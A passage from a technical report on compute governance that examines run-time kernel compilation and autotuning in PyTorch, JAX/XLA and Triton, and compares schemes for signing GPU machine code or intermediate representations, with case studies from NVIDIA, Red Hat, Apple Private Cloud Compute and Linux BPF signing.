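add_one(torch.ones(5, 5))  # reuses the second version
```

On the first call, PyTorch compiles a version for 3 × 3 inputs only and adds a guard that checks the shape. The 4 × 4 input fails the guard, so PyTorch recompiles. Because both dimensions have changed, it treats both as variables in the second version, which therefore accepts the 5 × 5 input too. PyTorch calls such variable sizes dynamic shapes.

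PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* (2023) counts the graphs PyTorch makes for a function called with vectors of 10, 20, 30 and 40 numbers. PyTorch makes four graphs with dynamic shapes off and one with every size dynamic from the start. By default, it should make two, a fixed version for the first length and a general one for the rest.

Dynamic shapes don't prevent every recompilation. If the function tests the size, for instance to treat vectors of up to 30 numbers differently from longer ones, each outcome gets its own graph. Sizes of 0 and 1 usually get their own versions too, and so does a tensor with a different number of dimensions. Code compiled for a range of sizes can also be slower than code compiled for one. In PyTorch's FlexAttention, a customizable version of the attention step in language models, the compiler picks more conservative block sizes without the exact sequence length, according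 to the PyTorch developer drisspg (2025). PyTorch advises against making every size dynamic, because of bugs and possible slowdowns.

Its preferred method is for the programmer to mark the sizes that will vary, with a minimum and maximum if they are known. An authority could then review one graph for all sequence lengths from 2 to 4,096, for example, instead of waiting to see which lengths occur.

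Ordinary Python numbers also cause recompilations, because PyTorch treats them as constants and guards their exact values. PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025) describes a training program that lowers its learning rate after every step and recompiles each time. A counter that increases on every call has the same effect. Putting the learning rate in a tensor avoids the recompilations it causes. By default, PyTorch stops compiling a function after eight versions and runs any further cases in eager mode, with a warning. A signing scheme could use the same fallback when a new kernel has no signature, so that the program would continue, more slowly, with approved eager kernels.

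In some research, shapes change constantly. *Ab Initio Accuracy Beyond the Cutoff* (2026) describes a machine-learning simulation of tens of millions of atoms that recalculates at every step which atoms are close enough to interact. When an atom crosses the cutoff distance, the number of neighbouring pairs changes and a guard on that number fails. Dynamic shapes avoid the recompilation, but they don't help with CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of kernel launches that a GPU can replay with little work by the host. The recording includes memory allocations and launch settings, so the program has to record again when a size changes. The new recording can use the same kernels, so re-recording alone would not cause problems for an admission check that examines kernels when they are loaded.

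### XLA compiles the whole graph

JAX is stricter than PyTorch. When a program first calls a function marked with `jax.jit`, JAX traces the entire function into one graph of high-level operations, known as HLO, with no graph breaks. If the function has a Python if-statement that depends on a tensor's value, JAX raises an error, and the programmer must use JAX's own conditional operation, which becomes part of the graph. Every tensor in the graph has a fixed data type and shape, so JAX normally has to compile the function again for a new shape.

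OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks*, from the open-source project that develops XLA, sets out what happens to the graph on a GPU. Slightly simplified, XLA takes these steps:

1. It divides the work among several chips if the program uses them.
2. It simplifies the mathematics and decides how to lay out each tensor in memory.
3. It chooses a method for the most demanding operations, such as matrix multiplications, and autotunes them.
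4. It fuses other operations.
5. It fixes the order of the work and assigns a place in memory to every intermediate result.
6. It generates the code and a list of steps for the host to carry out.

OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters* lists three ways XLA generates GPU code. XLA can call a kernel from a vendor's library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, pass the operation to Triton, or translate the operation to LLVM IR itself. An authority could sign the library kernels in advance, but the other two methods produce new code for each program.

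OpenXLA calls the finished product an executable. It contains the kernels, the order in which to run them and a plan of the memory they use. A signature on an executable would therefore cover a complete computation, such as one training step, whereas a signature on a kernel covers only a part that could belong to almost any computation. But for NVIDIA GPUs, OpenXLA describes the code in the executable as PTX, which isn't yet machine code.

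### Compiling for TPUs

XLA also compiles for Google's own AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* follows a small calculation through the compiler on a rented TPU: a matrix multiplication, two normalizing steps and another matrix multiplication. The HLO graph began with about 25 operations. XLA ran 71 optimization passes on it, one of which replaced a division by 64 with a multiplication by 0.015625. The result was five fused kernels made up of 250 bundles, each containing instructions that several parts of the chip execute at the same time.

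Reviewers can read the HLO but not the compiler's later stages. In *How to build for TPU ?* on GitHub, an XLA developer confirms that the TPU part of the compiler isn't open source. Users get it as a prebuilt library, libtpu.

TPU code is easier to prepare in advance. MaxText is a program for training language models in JAX, and its *Features and diagnostics* explains how to do this. A single machine with no TPU can compile the training step of a 16-billion-parameter model for 512 TPUs and save it in a file that every host in the cluster loads. The file fixes the model size, the batch size and the whole learning-rate schedule, but some optimizer settings can still be chosen when the run starts. Loading the file with the wrong sizes or on the wrong hardware produces an error. Loading it with a different version of libtpu probably won't, but MaxText doesn't guarantee what will happen.

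For GPUs, MaxText needs at least one host with the same hardware as the cluster, probably because autotuning has to time code on a GPU. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* describes how to compile for an NVIDIA GPU on a machine without one, using a text file that lists the GPU's properties. This works only if the user turns autotuning off or supplies autotuning results from an earlier session. In Toulme's trace, the TPU compiler estimated the clock cycles for each fused kernel, from 2,120 to 3,140, which suggests that it relies more on prediction.

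TPU users do some autotuning too. OpenXLA's *Autotuning and Heuristics* describes Tokamax, a library of specialized kernels for JAX, some for TPUs. Tokamax's autotuner tries every combination of settings that a kernel's author has allowed and picks the fastest for each input shape and data type.

### Autotuning has to run the losers

Even experts find it hard to predict how fast a kernel will be. Larger blocks may reuse data better but leave too few registers for each thread, for example, and the best balance differs between chips and input sizes. So compilers measure. In Triton, a programmer lists the settings to try, perhaps a block size of 128 with 4 warps and a block size of 1,024 with 8. The programmer also names the arguments that should prompt a new comparison, such as the length of the input. Triton's documentation describes roughly this sequence:

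1. The program calls the kernel with a length it has not used before.
2. Triton compiles a version for each setting on the list.
3. It runs each version several times on the GPU and records how long it takes.
4. It keeps the fastest version and uses it whenever that length comes up again.

By default, Triton doesn't save the timings to disk, so the next run of the program repeats the comparison.

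An admission check would have to let every candidate kernel through, because a kernel has to run on the GPU to be timed. A malicious candidate could do damage even if it isn't selected, because candidates run on the job's actual data. Triton's documentation warns that a kernel that updates a value will update it many times during tuning unless the programmer arranges to reset it.

The number of candidates varies widely. In Triton, a programmer can supply a rule for discarding settings, or a performance model that predicts which are worth timing. Helion, a newer PyTorch language that generates Triton kernels, is at the other extreme. One Helion kernel can correspond to thousands of Triton configurations, and PyTorch describes a search that typically evaluates thousands of them. The search uses earlier timings to choose what to try next, so nobody can list the candidates before it starts. In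 an alternative from 2026, a language model proposes the candidates. PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* reports that this method times about a tenth as many and finds kernels that are about equally fast. This would leave fewer files to sign, but they would be no easier to predict.

Developers put up with slow autotuning because it produces substantially faster kernels. DevConf.US's *Warm Starts Over Fresh Runs* (2026), a conference talk summary, reports that starting from Helion's default settings took seconds instead of 10 to 20 minutes but gave kernels that were 14–31% slower.

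If tuning happened on separate machines, an authority could sign only the kernels that autotuning selects. Those machines would need accelerators of the same model that accept unsigned kernels. The authority could run them itself or allow each operator a few under supervision, but each would be an exception to the rule that accelerators run only signed kernels.

The autotuner's choice can also change from one session to the next. OpenXLA says that XLA's tuner depends on differences of microseconds, which heat, changes in clock speed or the host's scheduling of other work can affect. drisspg adds that another job on the same GPU can slow down whichever candidate is running. If one version really takes 31.7 microseconds and another 31.9, a slightly warmer chip during the first measurement could easily reverse their order. Two identical servers could then end up with different machine code for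 the same operation, and the two versions may round results differently.

### An illustration: 144 files from one function

The numbers below are invented, but they are modest for a kernel of this kind. Suppose that an authority wants to sign every machine-code file that one Triton function could need:

| What varies | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | 2 | 16-bit or 32-bit numbers |
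| Specialization of one argument | 3 | A length of 1, a multiple of 16, or anything else |
| Tuning setting | 12 | Four block sizes, each with three numbers of warps |
| GPU generation | 2 | Hopper or Blackwell |

That makes 2 × 3 × 12 × 2 = 144 files. A few might be identical, or fail to compile because they need too much memory.

A job that uses one data type and one kind of length on Hopper GPUs would compile 12 of the 144 files, time them all and keep the fastest. Covering every combination of data type, length and GPU takes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 files, so the other 132 exist only for comparison. The authority still has to sign those 132 if tuning takes place on the operator's accelerators. It could instead choose the 12 files itself and turn tuning off, but jobs would run more slowly wherever it chose badly.

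A new compiler version could change every file, and the authority would then need to sign 144 more. If a search like Helion's covered 1,000 settings instead of 12, the total would be 12,000. With torch.compile and fixed shapes, the count in the second row also grows, because Inductor generates new source for each length.

### What the caches save and what they check

Compiling and tuning again on every run would waste a lot of time (up to an hour for some of Meta's recommendation models, according to PyTorch), so both systems can keep the results. Ulgen, in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, describes several caches that work without any action by the user:

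| Cache | What it holds |
|---|---|
| FXGraphCache | Graphs in intermediate form |
| AOTAutogradCache | Joint graphs of the forward and backward passes |
| TritonCache | Triton's output, including cubins |
| AutotuningCache | Results of timing the candidates |
| PGO cache | Decisions about which sizes to treat as dynamic |

Mega-Cache packs all of these into one archive. The user runs the model once, calls `torch.compiler.save_cache_artifacts()` and stores the result. Another machine can load the archive before it starts work. An authority might find the archive convenient because it gathers the kernels from a whole run in one place, but it covers only the shapes and branches that came up during that run.

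Before using a saved file, PyTorch checks that the PyTorch and Triton versions match and, for NVIDIA hardware, that the GPU is the same. These checks show whether the file should work on the machine, but not who made it. JAX has its own disk cache, and its documentation warns that anyone who can write to the cache directory can run arbitrary code on the machine.

JAX stores compiled programs on disk only if the user chooses a directory, and by default it skips anything that took less than a second to compile. JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* lists the contents of the cache key: the HLO graph before optimization, the version of JAX's compiled library, the relevant XLA settings, the number and type of devices, and a few smaller items. As with Triton's cache, the key identifies the compiler's inputs, not its output.

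Keys can also change without any important change to the program. Some JAX functions include a memory address in their HLO, and the address differs on every run, so JAX never finds the saved version. Meta had a similar problem with torch.compile. The record of dynamic sizes led to unpredictable keys until engineers changed how PyTorch names its variables. Helion used to lose its tuning results if someone renamed a variable or edited a comment. An allowlist of such keys would reject a program that reviewers consider unchanged.

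Tuning results are perhaps the easiest part of these caches to review. An example in *XLA Tooling* is short and contains no machine code. It describes the GPU and the operation, then lists the winning time of 31,744 nanoseconds and six settings, including a block size of 32 and 4 warps. XLA can save such results in a directory and reuse them for other models, but users are responsible for discarding results from an older compiler, according to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*.

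When a cache has no suitable entry, torch.compile and XLA normally compile or tune again, whereas a strict admission check would reject the request. XLA's `--xla_gpu_require_complete_aot_autotune_results` option makes compilation fail if a tuning result is missing. PyTorch's experimental `aot_compile` produces a saved function that rejects inputs of a new shape. Whoever starts the program can switch off either restriction.

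## The case for compiling ahead of time and signing the machine code

The simplest way to deal with run-time compilation is to eliminate it. Developers would compile every kernel before a job starts, an authority would test and sign the machine code, and accelerators would run only signed code. Parts of this scheme already exist in commercial products and open-source tools. Their makers built them to protect users or catch corrupted files, and none presents them as a way to govern AI.

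### Why sign the finished file

If an authority signs a separate cubin for each exact GPU model, the operator's servers have nothing left to compile. This makes testing much more useful, because the authority could run a cubin on thousands of inputs, compare the results with a slow but trusted calculation, and then sign the same file. Every server with that GPU model would execute the instructions that passed. If the authority signed PTX instead, the next driver update could produce different machine code, and the old tests would no longer apply. Tests on the finished file could catch faults like the CUDA 13.4 bug that makes some Tile IR loops give wrong results.

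The authority also has fewer compilers to worry about. A cluster of 2,000 servers has 2,000 copies of Triton, ptxas and the driver's own compiler, all with settings that the operator controls. To compile ahead of time, the authority needs one build machine, which it can keep in its own building. A faulty or malicious compiler could still put something harmful in a cubin, but the authority would have a chance to find it before any operator received the file.

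The admission check can be very small, because a guarantee processor would only have to hash a file and verify a signature, without parsing a programming language or running a compiler. Rival states would find such a device easier to audit. If a job called an unsigned kernel, it would stop, and an honest operator would have to request a signature. Those requests would give the authority some idea of what operators are trying to do.

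The main drawback is that somebody has to know in advance which kernels a job will need. In the earlier illustration, one function needed 144 signed files, or 12 if the authority did the tuning itself. A fixed set of kernels is clearly more practical for production systems that repeat the same work every day than for AI research, which might not be able to accept one.

Machine code is also hard to review. NVIDIA documents PTX in detail but publishes little more than a list of instructions for SASS, its machine code. An authority would probably want to read the source code and compile it itself, so AI laboratories would have to hand over code they may regard as a trade secret.

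### NVIDIA's allowlist for vision programs

NVIDIA already offers an admission check of this kind for its Programmable Vision Accelerator (PVA), but not for its GPUs. The PVA is an image-processing unit in NVIDIA's chips for cars and robots. NVIDIA's *VPU Application Signing* explains how an administrator can restrict the programs that run on the PVA.

Developers compile PVA programs ahead of time into ELF files, a standard format for machine code. A script then calculates a "signature" for each file and writes it to an allowlist. When an application asks the driver to register a PVA program, the driver refuses unless the program's signature is in the list. The procedure doesn't involve a private key, so these signatures seem to work like the hashes in an ordinary allowlist, which identify a file but don't show who approved it.

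NVIDIA's build scripts automatically add every program they build to a list. This suits a developer who wants to keep other people's code off a device, but it means that no one separately decides whether to approve a program.

The location of the list depends on the operating system. JetPack is NVIDIA's software for robots and other small devices, and DRIVE OS is its software for cars, which comes in versions based on Linux and on QNX, a commercial operating system:

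| System | Where the list is | How to change it or turn off the check |
|---|---|---|
| JetPack | Files in `/etc/pva/allow.d/`, which a tool merges into one list | An administrator runs a command |
| DRIVE OS Linux | `/lib/firmware/pva_auth_allowlist` | An administrator writes to a debug file, if the device has one |
| DRIVE OS QNX, standard build or safety build with debugging | A default list that a custom one can replace | A user writes to debug files |
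| DRIVE OS QNX, safety build without debugging | Inside the system image | The developer rebuilds the image and flashes the device |

To add a program to the safety build's list, a developer has to build a new image and reflash the device with it. The list is part of the image that the device starts from, and this build lacks the debug files that can replace the list or turn off the check. NVIDIA doesn't give a reason for this restriction, but a carmaker that has tested a set of programs presumably wants the car to run exactly that set.

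Elsewhere the check is fairly loose. Since driver version 2007, it has been off by default when the system starts. On JetPack, a container can also bring its own allowlist, which the system adds when the container starts and removes when it stops. Anyone who can start a suitably configured container can therefore approve new programs.

### Red Hat's signed Triton cache

Triton normally loads a cached kernel whenever the key matches, without checking the file. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes an experimental fix called Triton Cache Extensions. Red Hat is unsure whether an attacker could use the weakness to take over a machine, but sees many ways a bad file could crash or corrupt a job.

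Triton lets users replace its cache manager, the Python module that finds cached files. Red Hat's replacement can search several caches in order, such as a signed, read-only cache for the whole company and then an unsigned one for the current job. Developers prepare the signed cache in these steps:

1. **Generate:** They run the program on a small scale so that Triton compiles the kernels it needs, or compile them ahead of time.
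2. **Approve:** They test the kernels and decide which are ready for production.
3. **Copy:** A script copies the approved files to a new directory and updates the file that records their locations.
4. **Sign:** The same script signs every file with a private key.
5. **Verify:** On the production server, the cache manager checks the signatures with the public key before it tells Triton where the files are.

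Red Hat tried this with Triton's vector-addition example on an AMD system. It signed a copy of the kernel, deleted the original from the ordinary cache and ran the program again. Triton used the signed copy without compiling anything. Red Hat then overwrote one of the signed files with 4,096 random bytes, and the next run stopped with the error "Invalid signature".

Red Hat corrupted `add_kernel.amdgcn`, which holds the kernel's assembly text. The GPU executes a different file, `add_kernel.hsaco`, so it would never have run the damaged one. The check still failed because it covers every file in the directory, including the intermediate forms.

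A missing kernel has a different effect from a corrupted one. Red Hat's example turns on a setting called `fallback`, so Triton compiles any kernel missing from the signed cache and saves it in the ordinary, unsigned cache. This keeps a job running when it encounters a new data type, for instance. But if an attacker deleted a signed kernel, there would be no error, and Triton would compile whatever source the program gave it. A strict admission check would need `fallback` turned off.

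The system can't sign kernels when Triton compiles them. During compilation, Triton writes a list of every file's location. Moving the files to the signed directory means rewriting that list, which would invalidate a signature made earlier. A different file layout could probably solve this, but each server would then need access to the private key.

A more serious limit for AI work is that Red Hat's cache manager can't check kernels that another program loads from its own cache. PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, both keep such caches. They call Triton once to compile a kernel, save the result and later load it with their own code. The signature check can run only during that first call. Many people use Triton only through programs like these, so Red Hat's system would miss many of the kernels they run.

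The cache manager verifies the files and passes on their names, and separate code then loads the kernel into the driver. Someone who can write to the directory might also be able to replace a file between the check and the load.

### Compiling whole models in advance with PyTorch

PyTorch has two tools that compile all or a large part of a model before a job starts. Neither signs its output, but each produces a file that an authority could sign. Like an XLA executable, the file also contains the order in which the kernels run.

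PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) describes the older tool, which is for inference. A developer exports the model as a graph, and AOTInductor compiles it, with optional autotuning, and saves the result as a `.pt2` file. A server can run this file from a C++ program without Python. PyTorch labelled AOTInductor a prototype in 2025 but has since dropped that warning.

One `.pt2` file can handle inputs of different sizes if the developer specifies in advance which sizes may vary. PyTorch's example is a small neural network that accepts batches of 1 to 1,024 inputs. The developer exports it with a batch of 8, and the compiled file also works for a batch of 1. A tool in NVIDIA's *Torch Inductor AOT Backend Guide* automatically detects the batch and image dimensions and marks them as variable. The authority could then sign one file instead of the hundreds that fixed shapes would require.

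By default, the compiled model doesn't check that its inputs have the right size and type. Users have to set `AOTI_RUNTIME_CHECK_INPUTS=1` to get an error message when they don't. A signature would prove that the kernels are the approved ones, but the program could still give them inputs of a size or type that nobody had tested.

A `.pt2` file can also include code from other compilers. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment* shows how to combine ordinary PyTorch operations with parts prepared by TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up inference. A signature on the file would cover both, but the authority would have to understand two kinds of compiled code.

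The newer tool, `aot_compile`, also supports training. PyTorch has documented it since April 2026 and still calls it experimental. A short example:

```python
def double(x):
    return 2 * x

example = torch.randn(3, 4, device="cuda")
saved = torch.compile(double, fullgraph=True).aot_compile(((example,), {}))
saved.save_compiled_function("double.pt")
```

PyTorch traces the function, generates and compiles its kernels, and does any autotuning before it saves `double.pt`. Another process can then load the file and run the function without compiling anything. The saved version accepts only the example's shape, data type and device, so a 4 × 4 input would fail a guard.

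The setting `fullgraph=True` disallows graph breaks, so `aot_compile` stops with an error where ordinary `torch.compile` would split the graph. Some programs would need rewriting to compile this way.

If any of the model's weights require gradients, `aot_compile` also derives and compiles the backward pass, and another process can load the saved file and train with it. In PyTorch's examples, though, the optimizer, which updates the weights after each backward pass, remains ordinary PyTorch code outside the file. The optimizer's kernels would need their own signatures, which should be fairly easy to add because most of these kernels come precompiled with PyTorch.

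PyTorch also suggests using `aot_compile` to prepare code on one machine for a different target device. It traces the function with fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but contain no numbers. An authority could use this to compile kernels for accelerators it doesn't own, though it would probably still need one of them for autotuning.

A signature on the saved file would not fully determine what the function computes. The function can read global variables from the program that loads it, and by default PyTorch drops nearly all guards on them. If a function multiplies its input by a tensor stored in a global variable, two programs could load the same signed file and get different results from the same input. Developers can also call `disable_guard_check()`, which lets the function run on any input it receives.

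### What Apple forbids on its AI servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to strict code signing. All code that runs on a PCC server must be in a trust cache, essentially a list of approved programs. Apple signs the trust cache and approves it for that particular server. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the trust cache, and nobody can change it while the server is running.

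Apple says that programs on these servers can't create JIT mappings, which are areas of memory where a program can write new machine code and then execute it. This prevents anyone from compiling or injecting code at run time on the servers' main processors.

The situation is less clear for GPU kernels, because the announcement doesn't explain how Apple produces them. A ban on JIT mappings wouldn't necessarily prevent run-time compilation for a GPU. The compiler can be an ordinary signed program that runs on the main processor, and it doesn't need a JIT mapping because the main processor never executes the resulting machine code.

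Apple's consumer devices often compile GPU code at run time. According to Apple's *Metal binary archives*, developers can distribute kernels in an intermediate representation called Metal IR, which each device compiles for its own GPU. They can also precompile the kernels to avoid the delay of compiling at run time. In a 2020 presentation, Apple explained that a device can reuse precompiled kernels from another device only if both have the same GPU and operating system build. Otherwise the system recompiles them. Apple chooses the GPUs and the operating system for its PCC servers, so it could easily precompile every kernel, and may well do so.

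Signatures that work only on specific servers are useful for governance. Apple signs some additional trust caches for its devices to work on only one machine and others to work on any. With machine-specific signatures, an authority could approve a kernel for one cluster without allowing every other operator to use it.

Users' devices enforce Apple's rules from outside the data centre. Each PCC server attests to its software, and an iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers with publicly logged software can read it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it. Outsiders can examine a release with the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, including a virtual PCC server that runs on a Mac.

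Knowing which machine code a server runs is not enough to know what the code does. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that outsiders can't rebuild the released files from it. The files also lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that help a reviewer follow machine code.

Dittmar and colleagues found one case in which the published source would have misled a reviewer. In the source, a PCC server verifies the signature on a token showing that the user's device is eligible for the service. When the researchers replaced this signature with zeros, the server still answered their request, so the check seems to be switched off. An attacker gains little from this, because each request also needs a second, valid token.

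*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues that even a perfect match between source and machine code wouldn't rule out Apple learning from users' data. Approved software has to read a request to answer it, and it could use the same access to calculate a training update. A reviewer would also have to examine the model's weights, its configuration and the tools it can call, because these affect what the approved code does.

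### Which checks would survive a hostile operator?

An operator with administrator rights could turn off NVIDIA's PVA allowlist on a JetPack device with a single command. The QNX safety build has no such switch, so its check would stay on even if an attacker gained control of the running system. But an operator who owns the device could flash it with a different image, unless the hardware accepts only images signed with someone else's key.

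Red Hat's check would not stop an operator that wanted to bypass it, and Red Hat doesn't claim that it would. The operator could leave the environment variable that selects the signed cache unset, or sign its own kernels and put its own public key in the configuration file. It could also skip Triton and give the driver an unsigned cubin directly. PyTorch's precompiled files have no signature check.

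PCC is much better protected against the people who run it. Administrators have no remote shell and can't load additional software. But Apple both runs the servers and holds the signing key, so it could approve any software. The public log makes this hard to do secretly, because users' devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log.

Apple's newer arrangement with Google is closer to what governance needs, because the operator doesn't hold the signing key. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Google owns the machines, but Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, which makes it harder for a single dishonest vendor to fake. Google Cloud lists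 its own Titan security chips, Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs among the hardware.

It isn't clear whether Apple also bans run-time compilation on these machines. NVIDIA's ordinary driver includes a PTX compiler, which Apple doesn't mention in the announcement. Google is also a willing partner, whereas a party to a treaty might look for a way to cheat.

PCC's enforcement method would also be hard to transfer to AI training. If a PCC server fails attestation, users' devices don't send it their data, so it has nothing to process. An AI laboratory that trains a model on its own data doesn't depend on anyone else's device, so the check would constrain it only if the accelerator itself were built not to run when attestation fails.

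The check therefore again belongs inside the accelerator's enclosure. Even there, checking each cubin as it arrives isn't enough, because an accelerator's memory holds both kernels and data. An operator could send unapproved machine code as if it were data, then queue a launch command with the code's address. The operator could also load an approved kernel and overwrite it afterwards.

The device would therefore have to launch kernels only from memory that it has checked, and prevent any later changes to that memory. Apple's ban on JIT mappings does much the same for an ordinary processor. This might be hard for a separate guarantee processor to do for a GPU, because it would have to track where everything is in the accelerator's memory. The accelerator's maker could probably build the rule into the chip more easily.

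An operator might also get an interpreter approved, meaning a kernel that reads a list of operations from its input data and carries them out. The operator could then run new programs without loading new code. If each operation were as large as a matrix multiplication, the interpreter might be almost as fast as ordinary kernels, so the authority would have to recognize interpreters and refuse to sign them.

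## The case for signing an intermediate representation

An authority that signs machine code has to issue new files for each GPU generation and often for each compiler release. It could instead sign a kernel in an earlier, portable form and let a trusted compiler close to the accelerator finish the translation. Android works roughly this way. Developers sign a package of portable bytecode, and the phone checks the signature and compiles the bytecode for its processor.

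For GPU kernels, the candidates are Triton IR, PTX, CUDA Tile IR and StableHLO. StableHLO is a standard, versioned format for the graph of high-level operations that JAX and other libraries pass to XLA.

### Fewer files that last longer

In the earlier example, one function needed 144 machine-code files. Triton IR fixes the data type, the specialization and the block size, but not the number of warps or the GPU. With two data types, three specializations and four block sizes, the authority would sign 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 files. PTX also fixes the number of warps, which had three options, so the authority would sign 24 × 3 = 72 PTX files. If the kernel uses instructions that tie its PTX to one architecture, as the fastest matrix kernels do, the total is again 144.

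Signing Triton IR would also allow some autotuning on the operator's own accelerators. A server could compile one signed file with 2, 4 and 8 warps, time all three versions and keep the fastest, without another signature. A search that changes block sizes would still need a signed file for each size.

Portable files can also outlast the hardware they were written for. Tile IR bytecode signed in January 2026, when only Blackwell GPUs supported it, could in principle run on the newer Rubin GPUs. It might run slowly, because its author would have chosen the tile sizes for Blackwell. Triton IR is less durable because it is an internal format that can change between Triton versions.

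### Text that a reviewer can read

In Triton IR, the main part of the vector-addition kernel looks roughly like this:

```
%a   = tt.load %a_ptrs, %inside
%b   = tt.load %b_ptrs, %inside
%sum = arith.addf %a, %b : tensor<1024xf32>
tt.store %out_ptrs, %sum, %inside
```

A reviewer can see that the kernel loads two blocks of 1,024 numbers, adds them and stores the result. In PTX, the addition becomes eight `add.f32` instructions, because each of the 128 threads handles eight of the 1,024 additions. The PTX is still readable, but the reviewer has to work out which numbers each thread handles. A program can search either form for particular operations much more easily than it can analyse SASS.

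Triton kernels often calculate a separate memory address for every element, using offsets and strides scattered over several lines. For better speed with Tile IR, NVIDIA now recommends stating each array's starting address, shape, strides and block size once, in a descriptor, and loading blocks through it. This would also help reviewers, who could see from the descriptor which region of memory the kernel is meant to access.

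The authority would have to remove file paths and line numbers from the text before signing it, or the same kernel from two laboratories would have different hashes.

### How the four forms compare

On NVIDIA hardware, the four forms differ mainly in how much work is left for the compiler below the signature:

| Signed form | Already fixed | Still open | Who maintains the compiler below | Code to trust |
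|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableHLO | Operations of a whole program, data types, usually array sizes | Division into kernels, use of library kernels, all tuning | OpenXLA, with parts from Triton, LLVM and NVIDIA | XLA, Triton, LLVM, NVIDIA's libraries and ptxas |
| Triton IR | One kernel's operations, data types and block sizes | Number of warps, data layout, registers | Triton's developers, LLVM and NVIDIA | Triton's later stages, LLVM and ptxas |
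| Tile IR bytecode | One kernel's operations, data types and tile sizes | Threads, use of memory and tensor cores, registers | NVIDIA | tileiras or the driver's copy of it |
| PTX | Each thread's instructions, number of warps | Registers, merged instructions, removed calls | NVIDIA | ptxas or the driver's compiler |

The authority would learn the most from StableHLO, because one file can describe a complete training step. It would also have to trust the most code, since LLVM alone has millions of lines and XLA adds many more. StableHLO's `custom_call` operation refers to outside code by name. A signature on the graph would cover the name but not the code, so the authority would have to approve that code separately or forbid the operation.

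Signing PTX requires the smallest compiler but saves the fewest signatures. Tile IR may be a good compromise, since it is about as readable as Triton IR and NVIDIA says its published specification defines its formal semantics, meaning exactly what each operation does.

All four rely on a closed NVIDIA compiler for the last step. A Chinese verifier might reasonably object to relying on an American company's unpublished code, and signing StableHLO instead of PTX wouldn't help. On AMD hardware, signing Triton IR would avoid this problem because the whole compiler is open source.

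### What the signature doesn't cover

The host supplies a kernel's arguments at launch, after the authority has signed the kernel. For the vector addition, these are three addresses and a length. The host also decides how many instances to launch. If it launches 96 instances instead of 97, the GPU never adds the last 128 of the 98,432 numbers. If it gives a length greater than the vectors' real length, the bounds check passes for elements beyond the end, and the kernel reads and overwrites whatever is stored there. A host could also fill the second vector with zeros and use the approved kernel to copy data elsewhere in memory.

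Signed machine code has the same gap. The authority could also sign limits on the kernel's arguments, but the device would then need the true size of every array.

Tuning settings are easier to control. The number of warps can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers, and so how the total is rounded. ptxas options such as `--fmad` also affect rounding. The authority could sign a list of permitted settings, such as 2, 4 or 8 warps, together with the IR.

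Compiler errors are the most serious of these gaps. The Tile IR bug in CUDA 13.4 would affect a signed file as much as any other. A dishonest operator could also look for such bugs, then submit IR that seems harmless to reviewers but compiles to something else. The authority could test each file with a particular compiler version and make the signature valid only for that version. It would then need to test and sign each file again after every compiler release, which is much of the work that signing IR is supposed to save.

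### Where would the compiler run?

If the final translation runs on an ordinary host CPU, the operator can replace the compiler or change its output. The compiler therefore has to be inside the trusted boundary, and the guarantee processor seems the obvious place for it.

But rival states have to be able to audit that processor, and Triton's later stages and LLVM would probably be far larger than everything else on the chip. NVIDIA distributes ptxas only as a compiled program for ordinary server processors, so NVIDIA would have to adapt it, and the otherwise open design would then contain a closed-source program.

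The authority could instead run the compiler on its own machines. People would review the IR once, and the authority's servers would compile it and sign a cubin for each GPU model and compiler version. This would save reviewers' time, but the accelerators would still check signatures on machine code. Alternatively, the compiler could run in a TEE on the operator's server and sign its own output. The accelerators would then trust the compiler's key as well as the authority's.

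### BPF programs in Linux

The closest real case is the signing of BPF programs in Linux, though it is unrelated to AI governance. BPF lets users load small programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The programs arrive as portable bytecode. A verifier checks them for unsafe memory access and other violations, and a JIT compiler can then translate them to machine code. A signature on a BPF program therefore covers an intermediate representation, and the JIT compiler has to be trusted to translate it correctly.

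Linux developers couldn't simply sign the bytecode, because other software changes it before the verifier sees it. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* lists four changes, which the Linux kernel and libbpf, a library that runs outside it, make between them:

- They insert a number for each map (a block of data that BPF programs can use), and the number differs on every run.
- They adjust the positions of fields in Linux's data structures, which differ between Linux versions.
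- They replace the names of Linux functions and variables with identifiers or addresses on that machine.
- They create maps for the program's global variables and fill in the starting values.

A developer can't sign the final bytes in advance because they depend on the machine. A signature on the original bytes fails because the Linux kernel receives different bytes.

### The signed loader

In 2021, Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of BPF, introduced the light skeleton, a package that contains a small BPF program called a loader. The loader makes the machine-specific changes itself and then loads the real programs. The loader's instructions are the same on every machine, so a developer can sign them. Singh (2025), in *[PATCH 00/12] Signed BPF programs*, built a signing scheme on this idea, and Linux 6.18 included it.

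The real programs and everything needed to set them up are in a map called the metadata. The signature covers the loader and a hash of the metadata:

signature = Sign(loader ‖ H(metadata))

The build tool writes the 256-bit hash into the loader's instructions as four 64-bit constants. Loading then takes these steps:

1. Software outside the Linux kernel creates the metadata map, fills it and freezes it, so that it can no longer change the contents.
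2. The Linux kernel verifies the signature on the loader.
3. Security modules decide whether to admit the loader.
4. The loader runs and compares the metadata's hash with its four constants. If any part differs, it stops.
5. Otherwise, the loader adapts the real programs to the machine and loads them.

The map is also exclusive, meaning only a program with the loader's hash can use it, so another BPF program can't alter the metadata between the check and step 5.

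### Why the security developers objected

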